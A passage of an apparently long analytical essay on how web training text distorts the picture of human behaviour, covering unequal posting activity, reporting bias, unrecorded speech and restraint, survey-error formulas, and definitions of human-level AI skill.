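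This inequality also persists over time. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) divides data from X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, into five-day windows. One of its measures is the average divided by the standard deviation, the reciprocal of the middle number in the formula above. This ratio was usually close to zero, which means activity was very unequal, and it showed no strong trend in most of the datasets. The main exceptions were counts of posts, which were sometimes fairly even within a window. Pecile and colleagues suggest that five days may be too short for extreme posters to get far ahead of everyone else. A training corpus covers years, so the short-window figures probably understate the inequality in a model's training data.

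The number of posts people write is an imperfect measure of how many words they write, and Wikipedia shows how much this can matter. In 2006 its co-founder Jimmy Wales reported that the most active 2 percent of users had made 73 percent of the edits. The programmer Aaron Swartz then counted letters instead of edits in some articles. He found that occasional contributors had written most of the surviving text, while regulars had made many small corrections. So counting edits can make a corpus look more concentrated among a few writers than it is. But if prolific posters also write longer posts, counting posts makes it look less concentrated.

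The platforms also differ greatly in how much they contribute to training data. Wikipedia is in nearly every documented corpus. Reddit sells access to its posts to Google and OpenAI, and some open datasets have drawn on the archive that Machado and colleagues used. X limits what outsiders can copy, but its owner trains the Grok models on the posts. Some specialized models, including the Korean one that Kim and Noh used to classify comments, are trained on comments from news sites. The Twitter studies are therefore most useful as evidence of how people behave when posting is easy, while the Reddit and Wikipedia figures are more relevant to what most models learn.

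### Whether heavy writers behave differently

By the identity, this inequality matters only for traits that correlate with how much people write. For many traits the correlation seems to be small. Pew found that the most active tenth of American Twitter users were much more likely than the others to be women and to say they regularly tweeted about politics, but the two groups differed only modestly in many attitudes. A model trained on those tweets would learn from far too much text about politics, more of it by women than by men, but would still reflect many of the attitudes roughly correctly.

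*The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) examined why political discussion seems nastier online than face to face. Its eight studies, with 8,434 participants, used surveys in the United States and Denmark as well as experiments, and found little sign that the internet turns pleasant people unpleasant. The people who were hostile online were mostly hostile offline too. They tended to want status badly, and more people could see their behavior online. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, the people who said they were hostile online were also hostile offline and scored higher on seeking status.

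People who are hostile online have more influence on training text if they also write more. In three of Bor and Petersen's surveys, the correlation between being hostile online and talking about politics online was 0.57, 0.60 and 0.69, according to their appendix. Those figures are inflated, though, because both questions measure how often somebody does something, and a person who never discusses politics online can't be rude while doing so.

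A better test uses a trait that doesn't depend on posting. The same surveys measured status-driven risk taking, with statements about, for example, wanting to be famous and powerful despite a high risk of assassination. Its correlations with talking about politics online were 0.26, 0.39 and 0.36. Respondents rated their own online political talk on a seven-point scale, which is less precise than counting words, but all three correlations are larger than the 0.18 that was enough to multiply a trait's share by 2.6 in the example.

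In the Naver study, Kim and Noh trained a classifier to sort comments into civil, uncivil (general rudeness and personal attacks) and hateful (attacks on a social group), and ran it on a sample from each level of activity. Among the least active 40 percent of commenters, 39 percent of comments were uncivil or hateful. The figure was 56 percent for the most active tenth, excluding the top 1 percent, and 60 percent for the top 1 percent. Hateful comments alone rose from 6 percent in the least active group to 15 percent in the most active.

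The study doesn't give a figure for people in the middle, between the least active 40 percent and the top tenth. If they wrote like the least active, about 41 percent of the average commenter's comments would be hostile, compared with about 48 percent of all comments. The real gap is probably slightly smaller, since people in the middle are likely to be somewhat ruder than the least active. So the heavy posters make the comments noticeably more hostile, but most of the hostility would be there without them. The comments come from the most-read news stories on a single site, and Kim and Noh found the largest differences in hostility in the politics section.

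Studies of Reddit often report a more dramatic number that is easy to misread. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 18 months, only 3.1 percent of active accounts posted anything that a classifier rated as severely toxic. Those accounts wrote 33.3 percent of all comments, toxic or not. This seems to show that toxic people write about eleven times their share of comments.

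But an account joins the toxic group by posting a single such comment, so people who comment more have more chances to join. If every comment had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, somebody who wrote 10 comments would have a 1 percent chance of joining the group, and somebody who wrote 1,000 would have a 63 percent chance. Heavy posters would be overrepresented in the group even though their comments were no more likely to be toxic than anyone else's. The Naver comparison avoids this problem because it uses the fraction of each group's comments that are hostile. The size of the Reddit group also depends heavily on the threshold. When Lee and colleagues counted comments that half of readers, rather than nine-tenths, would probably find severely toxic, the group grew to 33.1 percent of accounts.

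### Supersharers

The most extreme case is the sharing of false news. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) matched American voter records to Twitter accounts and followed 664,391 registered voters from August to November 2020. The 2,107 people the researchers call supersharers, 0.3 percent of the group, posted 80 percent of the tweets that linked to fake-news sources.

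The 80 percent refers only to Twitter links to sites that pass themselves off as news outlets but lack a news outlet's editorial standards. Links to other political news were also concentrated, though less so, with 80 percent coming from 11,199 people, or 1.7 percent of the panel.

Supersharers posted about three times as many political links as those 11,199 people, at 15.9 a day compared with 5.0. About 18 percent of the supersharers' links (2.8 of the 15.9) went to fake-news sources, compared with about 2 percent for the others. Both differences contribute to the covariance. Someone who believed every false story but posted once a month would have no noticeable effect on the text, and a very active person who linked only to reliable newspapers would add no false news to it.

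At most an estimated 7.1 percent of supersharers were bots, and the researchers found no sign that the rest used automation more than other users did. The average supersharer was 58 years old, 17 years older than the average panel member, and 59 percent were women. So the heaviest posters aren't always the young men people tend to picture. When a few hundred or a few thousand people supply most of the text on a narrow subject, their characteristics matter, and anyone is unlikely to guess them correctly in advance.

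### Mistaking the text for the people

Readers also misjudge size bias. Lee and colleagues asked Americans to estimate what share of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, and what share of the site's content those accounts had written. In their first study, the average guess was about 38 percent for both. The guess about content was close to the true figure of 33 percent, but the guess about accounts was more than ten times too high.

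Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that social media distorts people's idea of what is normal because the most active writers outweigh everyone else. The norms that appear online are often more extreme than those offline, so people come to believe that others hold views that most of them don't. A paper by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, described in Iyer (2025), *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, warns that the most outspoken users also mislead social scientists who study public opinion through posts.

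The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) gives a commonly cited figure, that 10 percent of users produce over 90 percent of political content online. That may well be right for some platforms, but it shouldn't be applied to the whole web, because the most active tenth of Naver's commenters wrote only half of the comments.

A language model can correctly predict how often toxic comments occur on Reddit, but its output isn't evidence of how often an ordinary person would write one.

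### Heavy writers who help

Activity can also correlate with good conduct. Some people spend their evenings answering strangers' questions about programming or tax forms, and others have spent twenty years fixing Wikipedia's articles on beetles. Suppose the most active 10 percent of members on a question-and-answer site write 80 percent of the answers, and 60 percent of these active members know the subject well, compared with 20 percent of the other members. Only 24 percent of all members know the subject well, but they write 52 percent of the answers. Size bias roughly doubles the experts' share here, and a model that learned from the site would be better as a result.

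There is less research on prolific helpers than on prolific nuisances. The closest match is *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), a study of Community Notes, the feature of X that lets volunteers attach corrections and context to misleading posts. It found a Gini coefficient of about 0.68 for the number of notes per author, on a scale from 0, where everyone writes the same number, to 1, where one person writes them all. So a committed minority writes most of the notes. The coefficient doesn't measure quality, so the most prolific note-writers could still be better or worse than the occasional ones.

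The helpful and hostile writers probably don't cancel out in a trained model, because they tend to write in different places. When a model responds to a question about a programming error, it draws on text by different authors than when it responds to an angry remark about an election. In each context, the most prolific authors still get the most weight.

### Why more text doesn't cure the skew

A corpus of trillions of words can still give an inaccurate picture of people. Adding text reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the authors' relative weights unless the new text comes from different people. If every author wrote ten times as much, E[wB] and E[w] would both be ten times as large, so the trait's share of the text would be the same.

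Survey researchers have the same problem when people choose for themselves whether to take part. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity for the resulting error, which follows from the one for size-biased sampling. Let w be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, so that the sample contains n of the N people in the population, and let f = n/N be the fraction included. The average of w is then f, and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Putting these into the formula for the distortion gives

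sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having the trait. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.
- √((1 − f)/f) measures how much of the population is missing. It is zero when the sample includes everyone.
- σ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population. If everyone were alike, σ would be zero and any sample would do.

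In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and in a large population that difference is tiny. When people select themselves, ρ can be many times larger and still look negligible.

Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, applied the identity to two American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. One recruited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, run by the Census Bureau, received about 75,000. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given, which provided a nearly accurate benchmark. Both surveys overestimated how many adults had received a first dose, yet reported tiny margins of error. A much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos was more accurate.

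The final version of the paper, in *Nature*, put the Facebook survey's error in May 2021 at 17 percentage points. With a sample of 250,000 from about 255 million American adults, √((1 − f)/f) is about 32, and with about 60 percent of adults vaccinated, σ is about 0.49. The correlation that would produce this error is 0.17 ÷ (32 × 0.49), or about 0.011. That is far too small to notice in most settings, yet it made the survey only about as accurate as a random sample of eight people.

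India had a similar case. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared a survey with a median sample of 25,000 and a designed survey of 2,700 against the government's vaccination records. Both surveys overestimated vaccination, and the larger one was further off.

The middle term in Meng's formula shrinks as the sample grows, but the error may not, because ρ can grow too. Suppose that vaccinated people are twice as likely as unvaccinated people to answer a survey, and that the organizers double everyone's chance of answering by sending more invitations. The mix of respondents stays the same, so the error does too, with the rise in ρ offsetting the fall in the middle term. *Big data, big problems*, a reply to Bradley and colleagues, notes that they themselves acknowledge that a rising ρ doesn't imply that the sampling method has become worse.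 Similarly, fetching twice as many pages from the same kinds of sites wouldn't reduce a web crawl's error.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) also objects that the formula leaves out errors other than biased sampling, and that no single number can measure whether a survey is good enough for every purpose. Both points apply to text. People don't always write what they think, and the formula doesn't account for this. A corpus that gets the overall level of an attitude wrong may still accurately show how the attitude changes from year to year.

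### Whether removing duplicates flattens the weights

Developers usually delete duplicate text before training. Because the most active accounts repeat themselves and each other, this should considerably reduce their advantage for some kinds of posting, without eliminating it. Retweets, which copy somebody else's post, made up 74.7 percent of the average supersharer's tweets and 32.7 percent of the average panel member's. On an average day, a supersharer posted 15.9 political links and a panel member posted 0.3, a ratio of 53. If the same retweet rates held for those links, removing every retweet would leave about 4.0 and 0.2, a ratio of 20.

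Deduplication would reduce the skew less on Naver. Kim and Noh found that a few of their most active commenters pasted the same comment repeatedly, but not enough to affect the main results. Most of the heavy commenters' output seems to consist of different comments, which a program that looks for matching text would not delete. Deduplication could even increase the skew in places, because people who post rarely may be more likely to write something short and common, such as "congratulations" or "thanks, this worked".

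Limiting the amount of text kept from each author would directly reduce the weight of the most active writers. In the example about insulting strangers, each heavy writer produces 36 times as much text as an ordinary writer. If a developer kept at most twice the ordinary amount from each person, the heavy writers' share of the text would fall from 80 percent to about 18 percent. The share written by people who enjoy insulting strangers would fall from 17 percent to 7.7 percent, close to their 6.5 percent share of the population.

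Such a limit requires knowing who wrote what. This is possible on Reddit or Wikipedia, which attach usernames to contributions, but not for most other web pages. The limit would also discard most of the work of the person who has answered 5,000 questions about tax forms, so a developer who wants a useful model has a good reason not to impose it.

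## What people do that is never written down

If everyone alive wrote and a developer kept the same amount of text from each person, the corpus would no longer favor people who write more, but it would still leave out most of what people do. Nobody writes down each breath, and hardly anyone writes about a bus that came on time.

### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. They looked up phrase counts that Google had compiled around 2006 from about a trillion words of web text.

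| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

"Murdered" appears about four times as often as "breathed" and seven times as often as "blinked". Eight billion people take roughly 20,000 breaths a day each, and there are somewhere around 450,000 murders a year, so humanity takes over 100 billion breaths for every murder. (Some of the murders in the text happen in novels, and some of the victims are songs.)

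The number of times text mentions an act equals how often the act happens multiplied by the average number of mentions per occurrence. Gordon and Van Durme's figures for crashes give a rough estimate of that average. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times, or about 2.7 mentions per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash. The text also covers other years and countries, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

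People leave some things unwritten partly because, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, they try to say as much as their listener needs and no more. They rarely mention that people breathe, for example, because listeners already know it. Writers also choose subjects that interest readers, so they write about plane crashes disproportionately often. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people never state some knowledge because they acquire it by handling things before they can talk.

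A system that treats text as a fair sample of events can reach badly wrong conclusions. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its knowledge base were.

But people also imply ordinary facts without stating them. Somebody who writes "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Modern language models evidently learn a lot this way, since any of them can identify breathing as more common than murder. A model will therefore be less ignorant than the raw counts suggest, but how far inference makes up for missing text has to be tested.

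### Whether larger models overcome it

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested this with models that connect images to text. People who caption a photograph seldom mention what is absent from it, how many things it shows, how those things are arranged, or what happened before and after. They estimate that only 0.1 percent of captions in LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images, contain a real negation, such as "a dog without a collar", while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent.

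One test gave models a picture and four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red", only one of which was true. Guessing would score 25 percent, but five models of different sizes trained on LAION scored between 11.5 and 13.2 percent because they tended to ignore "not" and pick a caption naming a color that the chair had.

Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion images. More training hardly helped with negation and didn't help at all with questions about before and after. Adding captions translated from other languages raised one model's negation score from 11.5 to 15.5 percent and lowered its other three scores. That suggests speakers of many languages leave out the same things.

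Models with undisclosed training data did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97 percent on before and after but 65 percent on negation, where people score 100 percent. The strongest models in the test date from 2024, and current ones probably score higher. Since the developers don't say what data they bought or made, a high score wouldn't show that scale alone had solved the problem.

Asking for the missing information did work. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption 100 photographs. Under ordinary instructions, 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation and 2 referred to before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking for one kind of information didn't produce the others, however, so a developer has to know what is missing before paying anyone to supply it. That is easy enough for counting and negation, but nobody has a similar list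 for human conduct.

### How much language is speech

Most human language never becomes text. In *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* (Guardian, 2026), the historian Ada Palmer and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that language models learn from books, posts and scripted film dialogue but have minimal access to unscripted conversation, which is most of what people say. For example, the permanent record of an online quarrel omits the later phone call in which the two people make up.

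Ancient Rome shows how misleading surviving text can be. About 10 percent of surviving Latin is by Cicero, and it contains 70 percent of the surviving uses of the Roman word for "republic". Per word written, he used it about 21 times as often as everyone else whose writing survives. Someone reading the surviving text could easily conclude that Romans in general talked about the republic constantly.

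Palmer and Schneier also say that people are more vicious online than face to face. Bor and Petersen's surveys suggest otherwise, since people who were hostile online were mostly hostile offline too. But the argument about quarrels holds even if people behave the same in both places, because only online quarrels leave a record.

In *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) estimated how much people talk by combining 22 studies in which 2,197 people wore a device that recorded short clips, often 30 seconds long, several times an hour. The wearers didn't know when it was recording. Men spoke an average of 11,950 words a day and women 13,349, and individuals ranged from under 100 to over 120,000.

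The newest analysis, by Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl, finds that people speak about 12,700 words a day on average. In an interview, *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), Mehl says that the figure fell by 338 words a year from 2005 to 2019. The Atlantic's *Another Symptom of Growing Isolation* puts it at 16,632 at the start of that period and 11,900 at the end.

For the amount of text, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that the part of the web that search engines index held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, in a later version of the paper. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read, and one token is about 0.8 English words. So:

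- 12,700 words × 8.2 billion people ≈ 104 trillion spoken words a day
- 510 trillion tokens × 0.8 ≈ 408 trillion written words
- 408 ÷ 104 ≈ 4 days

Humanity speaks as many words in about four days as the whole indexed web contains.

Both inputs are uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens for the web, which alone would put the estimate between 1 and 16 days. The recordings that Tidwell and colleagues combined come from the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia, and include nobody under ten. The estimate would be 26 days if the world average were 8,000 words a day and the web were at the top of its range, and less than one day if the average were 16,000 words and the web were at the bottom.

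That compares a few days of talk with decades of writing. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, including posts that search engines can't reach. At 12,700 words a day, people speak about 38,000 trillion words a year, roughly 95 to 260 times as many as they upload.

A small sample can be accurate if whether words get written down doesn't depend on their content, but Meng's formula for survey error shows that even a weak correlation between the two can cause a large error. The formula multiplies three terms: the correlation between having a trait and being sampled, a factor that grows as the sampled fraction shrinks, and the trait's standard deviation. People upload around 0.7 percent of the words they produce, which makes the second term about 12. Suppose that 10 percent of all words belong to quarrels, which gives a standard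 deviation of 0.3. A correlation of only 0.02 between being in a quarrel and being written down would add 0.02 × 12 × 0.3, or about 7 percentage points, so quarrels would make up about 17 percent of the text.

There is some evidence that speech and writing differ in content. *Fabla*, a study of an app that records spoken answers to researchers' questions, compared voice diaries with typed ones. The spoken entries were over 300 words longer on average, with less negative emotion, fewer uses of "I" and more of "we". This is only suggestive, because a diary for a researcher isn't a conversation. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* used clips of real conversation from 542 Americans and found that people seldom use moral language when they talk, though a reader of comment sections might expect otherwise.

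### Bodily work and private talk

A care worker who lifts a frail man out of bed adjusts her grip when he stiffens, and talks to him so that he doesn't panic. Her employer's manual may cover bending the knees and explaining each step, but not how hard to pull. She might lift people like this thirty times a week for years and never write about it. People also write nothing about most of the cooking, cleaning, building and childcare they do. Parents do write on forums, but usually about problems, such as a baby who won't sleep.

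The missing detail limits what a model can learn to do. It also matters for conduct, because much of ordinary decency consists of this kind of work. A corpus with little of it leaves out a great deal of patient behavior, mostly by people who would never think it worth describing.

Researchers sometimes record private talk, but they take care to keep it out of circulation. Tidwell and colleagues published their word counts but withheld the audio and transcripts to protect the speakers. In *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression*, the researchers collected speech from around 86 people's phones and destroyed the original transcripts.

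Even the recordings that survive are selective. *Grandchild contact and grandparents' positive and negative emotions in daily life* used recordings from which assistants, for ethical reasons, transcribed only the words of the person wearing the recorder. Participants could also delete anything they considered private. These are good rules, but they make the most intimate conversations the most likely to be lost, so even a developer who obtained every such archive would have few apologies between spouses.

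### Restraint

Some conduct leaves no text, often because it consists of not doing something. A woman reads a rude message from her brother and doesn't answer. Two neighbors stop mentioning their dispute over a fence. A shopkeeper notices that a customer has overpaid and hands the money back. These acts are probably very common, but a corpus contains almost no record of them.

Suppose that 100 people read an insulting comment. Five reply with insults, one replies politely, and 94 scroll on. Only 5 percent of the readers wrote insults, but insults make up 83 percent of the replies. A model that learns to predict replies will correctly learn the 83 percent. The page may show that the thread ended after six replies, but it doesn't show how many people read the comment and chose not to reply.

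The same problem affects more serious wrongdoing. Let p be the fraction of opportunities that people use to do something wrong. Let m₁ be the average amount of text about each wrong act, and m₀ the average amount about each occasion when somebody refrains. The share of this text that describes wrongdoing is

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Suppose one bookkeeper in a thousand steals in a given year (p = 0.001), every theft gets one article (m₁ = 1), and one honest year in a thousand gets an article of the same length (m₀ = 0.001). About half of the articles are then about theft. The text would match the true rate only if people wrote as much about each honest year as about each theft.

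This matters for the claim that an imitator misbehaves about as often as humans do, because calculating how often people misbehave requires counting the occasions when they could have misbehaved and didn't. The imitator in the earlier bookkeeping example learned from people's whole working days, including the uneventful ones, whereas a model trained on the web has learned mostly from accounts of bookkeepers who made the news.

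The distortion may be smaller than the formula implies, because a model responds to its context. When it continues a ledger, the relevant examples are other ledgers, where honest bookkeeping does get written down. Crime stories would influence a model much more when it writes about a bookkeeper than when it does the books. But companies publish few of their internal records, so the web has far fewer examples of bookkeeping than of writing about bookkeepers.

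Text doesn't always make people look worse than they are. Thieves who are never caught don't publish accounts of their thefts, and plenty of cruelty happens at home with no witnesses, so m₁ can also be tiny for conduct that people conceal. Restraint by powerful people often attracts attention. Historians, for example, have written a great deal about George Washington giving up his command. Gordon and Van Durme expect this pattern, since people report things they value, even unsurprising ones. The errors should be largest for everyday restraint, which is too trivial to mention. But nobody seems to have measured m₀ for any kind of conduct, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

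### Descriptions of people who don't write

People who write nothing still appear in text. Journalists interview farmers, anthropologists live in villages for years and publish what they saw, and manuals explain how to lay bricks. Court records preserve the exact words of people who would never post online. Newspapers and volunteers have even used news stories to find killings by American police that federal statistics missed. Training on all this gives a model far more information about ordinary life than we would expect from the writers' own habits.

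A model can learn facts about people who write little themselves from what others write about them, such as a journalist's article about a farmer or a grandson's posts about his grandmother. But learning how someone is described differs from learning how that person acts, so the model has to infer what the farmer would say or do next. The article might say that he "let the matter drop" without recording what he said when his neighbor brought it up again.

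People also describe themselves inaccurately. *Assessing language background and experiences among heritage bilinguals* describes a study that compared recordings of Americans and Mexicans with their own ratings of how talkative they were. The accuracy of those ratings differed between the two cultures, so we can't simply treat even first-hand accounts as records of what people do.

Models can sometimes learn to do something from a description of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements about a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including that it speaks German. When they later prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though the training had only described this behavior.

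The ability may depend on the model. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers gave models descriptions of several invented chatbots, including one called Axolotl that used words beginning with vowels. They then trained the models to behave that way. The descriptions made this training easier for GPT-4o but had no significant effect for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

These habits are simple, and the descriptions state them outright. Declining an advantage takes judgment about when it would be fair to accept one, and a short description leaves most of that out. Examples of people reacting might teach it better. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on first-person reactions that expressed beliefs about the self. In four sets of models, those trained toward feeling worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage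 points less likely to state a need of their own than those trained toward feeling worthy. Training toward feeling unlovable had no clear effect on behavior. So examples of people reacting can change a model's conduct fairly broadly, though not reliably, but conduct that nobody writes down provides no such examples.

Other tests show a gap between what models say they do and what they do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' answers about their own habits with human ratings of what they wrote. The average correlation was 0.09, close to zero. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40.

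Models simulate people with mixed success. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarizes studies in which models predicted individual Americans' votes well, and others in which they exaggerated stereotypes and underestimated how much people differ. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, also reports systematic differences between how models and people behave.

Several tests find that models play people as too agreeable, although reporting bias would suggest the opposite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared real customers with models playing customers. The models volunteered all the relevant information at once, cooperated when the service agent made mistakes, and never showed real frustration. Agents succeeded with 63.6 percent of the real customers and up to 77.8 percent of the simulated ones. *Analyzing and Correcting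 Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing human characters were kinder than real people. They couldn't fully play malicious characters even when the researchers wrote antisocial attitudes into the role.

Most of the models are assistants whose developers had trained them to be helpful and harmless, and the study of benevolence bias attributes the excess kindness to that training. The results therefore don't show that web text makes people look too nice, though they do show that a model trained on millions of complaints can still play an unconvincing angry customer. A clean test would compare recordings of what people do when they could have answered back with the output of a model that has only been pretrained.

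### What recordings and chat logs add

Developers have started to fill some of these gaps. In 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train its models. At 150 words a minute, a million hours is about 9 billion words, or as many as the world's population speaks in around eight seconds. Most people on YouTube are also performing for an audience. Film and television dialogue is even further from ordinary talk, and Palmer and Schneier note that police dramas fill a quarter of prime-time television. They mention a startup that pays people to record their phone calls, but doubt that anyone could do this on a large scale without serious privacy problems.

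Video could in principle teach a model some of the bodily skill that manuals leave out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice their figure for indexed text. But people choose what to film and post, so video has a reporting bias too, with many recordings of weddings and few of people sitting with a sick parent.

Private messages would come closer to everyday conversation. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, about twice the indexed web, and say that training on them would gravely violate users' privacy.

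Conversations with chatbots are easier to get, and several developers train on them unless users opt out. These logs include unguarded questions about illness, money and marriage that people might never post publicly. But they show how people talk to a machine, which may differ from how they talk to other people. In the comparison of simulated and real customers, UserLM-8b, a model that Microsoft trained on such logs to imitate users, still put nearly twice as many details, such as order numbers, into each message as real customers did. The logs also leave out messages that users decide not to send, so someone who types an angry reply and closes the window without sending it leaves the same record as someone who was satisfied.

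## What "human-level" means for skill

What people write down limits what an imitator can learn to do. But calling the imitator's skill "human-level" requires choosing a person to compare it with, and researchers have chosen very different people.

### Whose skill the definitions use

Most published definitions are attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever people can do with their minds.

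In *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare systems with skilled adults. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the scheme, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. For English writing, Morris and colleagues count only adults who are literate and fluent in English as skilled. Most people don't speak English, so even a "competent" system would write it far better than the median human.

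*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard for human-level skill, and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all such adults. It adapts tests that psychologists give people, covering ten abilities that each count for 10 percent of the score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing new long-term memories.

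Forecasters tend to set a higher standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, asked for a system that could pass as human under hostile questioning when competing against a person in the top 5 percent who can consult experts.

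*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, comes closest to using ordinary adults as the standard. It proposes giving people and systems the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people, which matters because a benchmark's "human score" depends on whom the researchers recruited.

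Some of these definitions don't describe any living person. Nobody is better than 90 percent of tax lawyers, 90 percent of translators and 90 percent of structural engineers at once. Even the milder standard excludes most people. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the sample's median on all ten of their mental faculties would match at least half of the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the real number is higher, but such a person would still be unusual.

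*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the well-educated-adult definition is precise about which human it means, but doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters a lot for an imitator, because the prompt changes which authors it imitates, so the same model could pass with one wording and fail with another.

### How far away a typical adult is

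*Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites census figures showing that 37 percent of Americans aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree in 2022. If "well-educated" means having a bachelor's degree, the term excludes 63 percent of these adults in one of the world's richest countries. Burnell and colleagues require only that people have finished high school, which excludes 9 percent.

Years of schooling are an imperfect guide to what people can do. The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 mostly rich countries and economies. On average, about a quarter scored at or below the first of five levels in literacy, so at best they could find clearly marked information in a short text. Only about one in eight reached the top two levels, where people can evaluate long and dense documents. Average literacy across humanity is surely lower, since most poor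 countries didn't take part.

A model can read far better than a typical adult but less well than a good lawyer. "Human-level reading" would fairly describe almost any level in between.

### How a chess model outplayed its teachers

Whichever human is the standard of comparison, a pure imitator gets its skill from its demonstrators. The chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest evidence that it can surpass all of them.

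They made three training sets from about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The sets were limited to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They trained a network with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on each set to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. They gave the networks no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings.

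Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The researchers had worked out Lichess ratings for those levels (about 1550, 1840 and 2140) by having them play bots that imitate human players. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

One model had learned from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the first nearer 1450. Neither surpassed the players it had learned from at a temperature of 1, which reproduces those players' own mixture of moves. A model that had learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them even at the low temperature.

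To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games by the 1000-rated model and compared the moves it made at each temperature. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points, from 37.8 to 39.95 percent, but in some positions the gain was over 5 points. The model also played the move Stockfish rated best 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one large blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. The lower temperature seems to have removed many of the blunders while changing the ordinary moves little.

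To explain why the third model failed, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like a player rated 2000 who does. The mistakes better players still make would then come from things none of them understand. To support this, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games. Moves were most varied in the 1000 set and least in the 1500 set. But these positions are mainly from openings and endgames, since nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique.

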